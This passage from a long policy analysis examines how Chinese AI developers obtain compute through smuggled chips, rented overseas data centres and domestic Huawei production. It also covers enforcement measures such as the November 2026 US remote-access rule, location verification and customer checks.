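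Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because an exporter has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, while the importer has less reason to lie since selling the chips is legal inside China. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port.

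If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 at twice those prices. This supports the view that smuggling is large, since Malaysia is only one route. The gap cannot show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 660,000, and some of the servers may already be in the list of alleged cases.

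### What smuggling costs the buyer

Smuggled chips have cost considerably more than lawful ones, but not enough to put off a well-funded developer. In one case that Epoch AI lists, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Epoch estimates that resale prices are generally 1.5 to 2 times the original. A developer that pays double for chips still pays normal prices for power, buildings and staff, so its model costs less than twice as much in total. The *Financial Times* even reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

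Prices may have risen since then. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) values the servers in a Taiwanese case, which use Nvidia's newer B300 chips, at $4 million to $5 million each. If these are ordinary eight-chip servers, that is at least $500,000 per chip, about ten times the price of a smuggled H100 in 2024. The difference is so large that the valuation may refer to bigger systems.

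Smuggled chips are also harder to service. Returning a faulty chip to the manufacturer reveals its serial number, which identifies the company that first bought it, so the buyer has to find an independent repairer or keep spares. This adds expense and may interrupt a long training run, but a large developer can plan for it.

Cluster size is a more serious constraint. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The largest orders on Epoch AI's list are for 2,400 and 4,800 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, a GPT-4-sized training run takes 39 days on 20,000 H100s but about 13 months on 2,000. A developer could combine many small purchases, but would have to connect mixed hardware and deal with many sellers, any of whom might attract attention. Chips bought in small batches are better suited to running finished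 models or training smaller ones.

A scheme as large as the Supermicro case could supply a frontier cluster. At Epoch's conversion rate, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would equal almost 29,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors have not alleged that the servers all went to one buyer, but if they did, that buyer would have gained more computing power in about three weeks than the 20,000-chip cluster in the example has. An approval-bound developer worried about a rival's next training run would therefore benefit more from stopping a few very large schemes than from closing dozens of small dealers.

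### Catching more of the chips

Customs officers have stopped some shipments. In the Taiwanese case, officials intercepted 56 of the B300 servers but 74 reached China, Morales reports. Malaysia has required exporters of advanced American chips to give 30 days' notice since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million, which the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A later seizure was worth US$12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two seizures are worth around 1 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade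 data.

American enforcement has had few resources for a trade of this size. When CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, BIS had a total budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from just three reported schemes, more than twice what BIS spent each year on enforcing export controls. More inspectors would help most if they also switched on a random sample of the servers they inspected, which would have exposed the alleged dummies however convincing their labels were.

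Paying informants could expose schemes that inspectors miss. A large scheme needs executives, brokers and warehouse staff, and any of them could report it. CNAS recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. CNAS thinks some smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million, so an informant might receive $20 million to $60 million. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025. Rewards are especially promising against the largest schemes, because more people know about them and the penalties are highest.

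Location checks would replace the visit to the warehouse with a test of the chip itself. One method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres.

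Kuala Lumpur is almost 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in China. A dummy server has no key, so it cannot answer, and moving a serial-number sticker does not change that.

The check is less informative when a chip doesn't respond, because the chip may be in China or may be broken, switched off or on a slow network. Regulators would have to treat a long failure to respond as a violation, or at least stop further sales to the owner until it explained the failure. A skilled buyer might also extract the key from one chip and use it to respond from another location, so the scheme depends on how well the hardware protects its keys.

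CNAS argues that BIS could introduce these checks without a new law by making them a condition of export licences. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that a rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS could therefore now attach the checks to more shipments. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips before export.

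Neither approach would recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already delivered. Location checks also cannot stop a Chinese developer from using a chip that stays in Malaysia, because renting computing power abroad is often lawful.

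## Renting restricted chips through overseas data centres

A Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one. Until November 2026, US export controls limited where a chip could go and which companies could receive it, but not who used it over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and sell a Chinese company remote access to them. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than twice the computing power of all their legal purchases. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule against the largest rentals. On the central estimates, the rule could take away more compute than smugglers have supplied.

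### Why renting was lawful

US rules treat an export as a movement, such as shipping hardware abroad or letting a foreigner download software. In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over the internet fell outside its rules, and repeated this advice in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence.

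The rules on buying chips were much stricter, because the 2023 licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia. A Chinese company needed a licence to put H100s in its own Malaysian data centre, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

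BIS could restrict rentals in third countries by attaching conditions to chip exports, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. It has much less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent in third countries and much less evidence that they rent in the United States. They probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

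### Known rentals

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the deal gives Tencent the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would finish a GPT-4-sized training run in three weeks.

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. If these were B200s, they are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s and would need four and a half months for the same run. Tan describes the cluster as large enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. This description is about right for 2026 but would not have been in 2023. If training runs kept doubling in size every six months after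 GPT-4, they would have grown 64-fold in three years, and even Tencent's cluster would need more than three and a half years for a leading run.

The most important renters are therefore companies with access to much larger clusters. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Tan. Chinese customers there have often reserved capacity for five to seven years, long enough to plan several generations of models around that capacity.

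Renting also avoids the main drawbacks of smuggled chips. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully can return faulty ones to the manufacturer, and it can put thousands of identical chips in one building. The renter doesn't pay a smuggler's markup either. Before November 2026, a well-funded Chinese developer that needed a large cluster had little reason to smuggle chips if it could rent enough of them overseas.

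### Estimating the total

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the total is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk began with clusters that Chinese companies had built or reserved abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. A cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, an American cloud company, affects the result most. Others belong to Tencent and Alibaba. INF Tech's range is narrow because its number of chips is known. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. It calculated the median with a computer simulation that repeatedly drew values from all these ranges.

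ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". Cloud companies do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk got no figures when it asked the four largest American providers. It has the least information about the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, though it has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching them persistently.

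The Tencent and INF Tech deals together account for only about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the median. Most of the rest comes from clusters whose size ChinaTalk had to guess and from the multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Some of this capacity may be open to other customers, in which case Chinese companies cannot count on having all of it at once.

The published range is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk considers rentals harder to estimate than smuggling, so the rental range should be at least as wide. But its upper end is only three times its lower end, while ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips, 193,500 to 1,345,000, spans a factor of seven. The simulation estimates the uncertainty in the total assuming the chosen input ranges are right, but it can't test that assumption. The evidence supports only a rough total of hundreds of thousands or more.

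### Does distance prevent large-scale training?

Latency, the delay as signals travel between China and the data centre, probably does not prevent Chinese developers from using these chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk says it probably does. If it did, rentals would help Chinese companies serve their users but do little to help them catch up with the frontier.

Training needs very fast communication between the chips in the cluster, but not between the cluster and the engineers. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to go there and back. Chips would sit idle much of the time if they had to wait that long at every step of a calculation, but an engineer who sends the cluster a program and checks on it a few hours later would not notice the delay. Moving the training data is also manageable, since 60 terabytes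 of text would take about 13 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second.

Distance becomes a problem when a developer splits one training run between sites, such as Johor and Shanghai, but splitting runs this way is becoming more practical. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect sites in different regions.

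Alibaba and ByteDance both seem to have trained their best models remotely, which is stronger evidence than any of this arithmetic. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than latency. A better reason to discount the million H100-equivalents is that many companies share them across many sites, so no single developer can use more than a fraction of them for one training run.

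### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts, one based on who uses the chips and the other on where they go.

The part on use requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country, including Japan and Malaysia, if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to customers headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case.

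"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS uses elsewhere in its rules. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster is almost eight times over the threshold and Tencent's is about 50 times over it. A GPT-4-sized run on 758 H100s would take almost three years, so a developer that stays below the threshold at one site cannot train anything close to a frontier model there.

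A developer might try to rent 700 H100s in each of 30 data centres. BIS anticipated this by counting the chips in "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A training run spread over 30 sites would almost certainly link them, but when running a finished model, each site can serve its own users without exchanging much data with the others. The threshold is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

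The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing significant compute to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

That penalty is weakest against a data centre that already has all the American chips it needs. Its owner might give up future purchases to keep a Chinese tenant with five years left on the contract. But most operators want each new generation of chips, and BIS is also threatening host countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or stricter licensing for chips.

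The rule's location-based part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The licence requirement makes it harder for a front company in South-East Asia to order servers without attracting attention, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case.

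### Exemptions and weak points

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the location licence as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Oracle can therefore keep sending chips to its own data centres in Malaysia. The exemption does not cover the part of the rule on use, so Oracle would still need a licence to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP there.

BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security, but the chips that run them can also train a language model. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance owns TikTok, so two of the biggest known renters could plausibly claim the exemption for some of their chips. An operator would then have to check what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

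The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Tan had warned six months earlier that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Renting there would bring closer American surveillance, but a developer facing a long gap between models might accept that.

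Much also depends on how readily the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Commerce Department has been less willing to act. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce had not. President Trump called both positions acceptable. If US policy towards Beijing softens, BIS could loosen the rule by granting more licences, without changing its text.

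The rule may also lead to legal disputes about earlier rentals to Chinese companies, because it contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions by BIS about their legal status. These assertions fit poorly with BIS's own advice of 2009 and 2014, and they could make operators more cautious than the threshold alone would.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Ten days after BIS issued the rule, Reuters reported that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expected serious delays. Moonshot usually has six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

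This forecast is about a complete cut-off, but existing data centres have until February to apply for licences, and Moonshot may find substitutes it has not yet planned for. Even so, the forecast suggests that rented chips supply a large share of the computing power behind one of China's strongest model families. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that overseas chips are too far away to use for training.

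Doubling the release interval could affect Moonshot's lag in two ways. If each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before, the average age of Moonshot's newest model rises from three months to six, so its average lag grows by three months and then stops growing. If instead each model brings the same improvement as before but takes twice as long, Moonshot advances at half its former speed. If it had been keeping pace with the frontier, it would then fall behind by another six months every year.

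Three extra months might cover one approval for a developer that must wait for approval. A gap that keeps growing would help that developer far more, because it could cover an approval for every generation of models. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two, since a developer with fewer chips can use the extra time to improve its methods but runs fewer experiments.

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would, AsiaOne reported. That seems likely, because customers of a blacklisted provider can rent from another one. But the rule may also push some demand to smugglers. ChinaTalk expected the 2025 ban on H20 sales to do this, and a developer that loses access to a cluster in Malaysia has a similar motive to buy smuggled chips.

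### Checking who the customer is

A data centre's operator can obey the rule only if it knows who its customers are. Banks have long had to identify their clients and the people behind them, a practice called "know your customer". The equivalent for a cloud provider is to establish where a customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, who owns shares in the customer, and how much compute the customer uses in total.

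The Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers in January 2024. Later that year, BIS created a scheme that let pre-approved data centres receive chips more quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to hand over detailed information about their customers, and that the host country had to give assurances about security. The screening condition on H200 sales, set out in the Federal Register, meant that for most of 2026 a company in China that bought licensed H200s had to check its remote users, while a data centre in Malaysia with better chips often did not.

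The new rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Tan describes several ways around such checks. A Chinese developer can rent through shell companies that hide their owners, disguise its location with a virtual private network, and split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. BIS is already stretched by physical shipments, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, so it is unlikely to catch many of these cases itself.

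Shell companies are a more serious problem for small rentals than for large ones. A new company with no products and no staff that wants 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion should make any provider suspicious. But large orders are not always caught early, as the alleged Supermicro scheme shows. A provider also earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate, so it has little reason to investigate thoroughly unless the penalties are severe.

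A chip seller has to judge the buyer before the chips leave, and may never see them again. A rental continues for years, so a cloud provider can observe how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can cut off access within minutes if it discovers the customer's real owner. A rental restriction could therefore be easier to enforce than a sales restriction of the same size, if the provider cooperates.

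### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to compute. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips were, and impose civil or criminal penalties on providers that broke the rules. Unlike the November rule, the Act would also cover data centres inside the United States.

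The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Tan, the House had passed a revised version by May 2026, but it had not become law. The bill has support from both parties, while industry groups and some foreign governments oppose it.

The bill would allow BIS to require licences for rentals but would not oblige it to do so. The November rule already does much of what the bill's supporters wanted in third countries, so the bill's main practical gain now would be the power to stop Chinese developers from moving to American data centres.

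### The case against restricting rentals

Some arguments against restrictions concern intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to. A Chinese developer that trains on an American company's servers might therefore reveal how large its models are and how quickly they are improving. Regulators running an approval scheme could use this information, since they need to know how close unconstrained competitors are before deciding how long a review can safely take.

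However, this argument is strongest for American providers, and the best-documented rentals involve a Japanese company and an Indonesian data centre. If Chinese developers choose third countries partly to avoid American surveillance, as Tan suggests, Washington loses less by restricting rentals there. BIS could also preserve some of the benefit by licensing rentals on condition that the operator reports how the customer uses the chips.

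Tan also raises the objection that the US government can use this threat only once. Before November, it could have kept the threat in reserve and cut off rentals quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous. Acting early gives China time to adapt and may provoke retaliation, such as the limits Beijing placed on rare-earth exports in 2025. But a later cut-off would do less damage, because Chinese companies can finish more models on rented chips in the meantime while Chinese chipmakers improve. BIS also reviews applications individually, so it can still tighten or relax the restriction in response to what China does.

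The most lasting harm could be that data centres turn to Chinese suppliers. Customer checks are expensive, and an operator in Thailand might eventually prefer Huawei's chips if they came with fewer conditions. Tan expects the South-East Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If the region moved to Chinese hardware, the US government would lose influence over who used it, including local developers that might become unconstrained competitors.

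Chinese suppliers currently have very few AI chips to export. Exporting more would not make up for the lost rentals, because each Huawei chip that a Chinese developer rents in Thailand leaves one fewer for use in China. Chinese developers can replace the compute they lose abroad only if Chinese factories make more chips or better ones.

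## Chinese-made chips and the total computing power available to Chinese developers

Chinese factories cannot quickly replace the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a forecast that Epoch AI updated in September. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal purchases, smuggling, domestic chips and rentals, compared with about 5 million owned by Google alone.

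### What limits Chinese chip production

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory placed beside them. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies with an older generation of machines. It prints the finest layers in several passes, which lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

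A designer can make up for sparse transistors with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially with area. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of

0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12 per cent.

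This is probably why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, whereas the previous model, the Ascend 910C, used two of about 665. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, but it also leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. Huawei avoided the yield problem for many of its 910Cs by using dies made by TSMC. It obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite the controls.

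Memory is now the tighter limit on Chinese chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share of that stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only 5,000 wafers of this memory a month at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

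Huawei has designed its products around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and moves 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR uses a more plentiful kind of memory and moves 1.6. If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of parameters to generate each token, the 950DT can generate 40 tokens a second and the 950PR only 16, although both have the same arithmetic speed. The 950PR is better suited to processing a user's prompt, which requires many more calculations for each byte read.

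### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips. In the last column of this table, each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as about three-quarters of one.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | High-bandwidth, foreign (stockpiled or smuggled) | 430,000 | 330,000 |
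| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, Chinese | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch estimates Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Broadcom, another American supplier and Google's partner, shipped more than twice Huawei's annual output in a single quarter.

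Epoch assumes that Huawei will have no foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2028. It uses SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts for CXMT and assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of that output in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the output of XMC, a Chinese producer with a tenth of CXMT's output, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

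The 4 per cent figure for 2026 includes chips with every kind of memory, while the 1 per cent forecast for 2028 counts only those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Such chips account for only about 0.5 per cent in 2026, so Huawei's like-for-like share doubles by 2028, and the fall from 4 to 1 per cent does not mean that Epoch expects Chinese memory production to shrink. The forecast also leaves out chips like the 950PR. Huawei's published plans include no successor with the same kind of memory as the 950PR, but if Huawei kept making 950PRs at the 2026 rate, its output in 2028 would be more than a third higher.

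More memory would close only part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 times. Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

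Other analysts are more optimistic about Chinese memory. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China could become self-sufficient by 2028 in HBM4-class memory, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use. That would help Huawei, but Epoch's calculation suggests that slower logic dies would still hold it back. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026.

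Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models. On that measure, its output rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. The memory shortage therefore limits Chinese developers more in training new models than in serving existing ones.

### The largest Chinese data centres

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks the site through satellite images. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the site's computing power at 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

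The comparison slightly understates what China has built, because Horinger is not its largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly owned and used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It is still only about a tenth the size of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, so the biggest Chinese sites are about two years behind.

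At the speeds assumed earlier, Horinger could finish a GPT-4-sized training run in about ten days. A run 64 times larger, like the one considered for Tencent's cluster, would take about 20 months.

Electricity is less of a problem. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.25 for the H100 cluster described earlier, but China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy for AI, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors.

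### What developers have done on Huawei chips

Huawei's chips have a better record running models than training them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to the company's use of Huawei chips.

DeepSeek is planning one of the largest known Huawei clusters, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. The order is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s and is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for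 new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed public account of training on Huawei chips. It describes the post-training of DeepSeek V4, which means training the finished model further for a particular purpose. The work covered both V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. With existing open-source software, training V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910Cs reached only 11.67 per cent utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Communication between chips took up about half of the measured working time.

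The team then split each layer of the model across fewer chips, overlapped communication with calculation, and used an AI agent to rewrite some of the slowest routines. Utilisation rose to 34.22 per cent, slightly above the 30 per cent assumed earlier for H100s, so the same chips could do almost three times as much training. Counts of H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, so they don't reflect gains like this or the losses from poor software.

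The result says little about frontier pre-training, the stage in which a developer builds a model from scratch. The team started with models that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, and its main fine-tuning set had about 10,000 examples of problems such as scheduling and transport planning. Its published stability test used V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps. Each step covered 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models read, so the whole test covered at most

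128 × 8,192 × 800 ≈ 840 million tokens.

High utilisation and a stable run on a small cluster do not guarantee the same at frontier scale. Frontier pre-training uses more than ten trillion tokens, at least 10,000 times as many as the small run, and frontier-sized clusters have more hardware failures and more communication between distant chips.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, is a better counterexample. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s, almost exactly the size of the one Tencent rented in Japan. Such a cluster could pre-train a strong model. But the parameter count does not show how much computing power Meituan used, because many large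 models use only some of their parameters for each token.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Pre-training on them is therefore probably practical, but there is no good public evidence that anyone has pre-trained a frontier model on them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

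### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before the October 2022 rule, although critics of the controls argue that China would otherwise have built one more slowly or not at all. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in 2015, aimed to reduce the country's reliance on imported chips. In 2017 Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to King's College London. Huawei released CANN, the software for programming its Ascend chips, in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on a trade blacklist.

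The controls have since led more customers to buy from Huawei. It overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute in 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in H20 exports. Futurum estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) gives $7.5 billion for 2025 and a company forecast of $12 billion for 2026. The two sources' figures for 2025 are consistent only if Huawei made more than 60 per cent of that year's sales in the last quarter, but both sources show rapid growth.

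Revenue is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency, because many of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch's production estimates do not support a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

Controls on finished chips also lead Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia to order more from Huawei, while controls on lithography machines and foreign memory make it harder for Huawei and its suppliers to fill those orders. Supply currently limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so extra orders do little to raise it right away. They may do more over several years by giving CXMT and Chinese equipment makers the revenue and confidence to expand.

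To help separate the effect of the controls from what China would have done anyway, researchers could compare Chinese companies' output with the production targets they set before October 2022. They could also compare CXMT's investment in high-bandwidth memory with its investment in ordinary memory, which is under much looser controls. If investment in high-bandwidth memory grew much faster after December 2024 than prices and worldwide AI demand would explain, the controls probably contributed.

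Beijing held back most imports of the H200 in 2026, so Chinese companies' orders could not show whether they would still want Huawei's chips if they were free to buy an alternative. The decision suggests that Beijing will now pursue self-sufficiency even when Washington permits sales, although earlier American controls may have strengthened that resolve.

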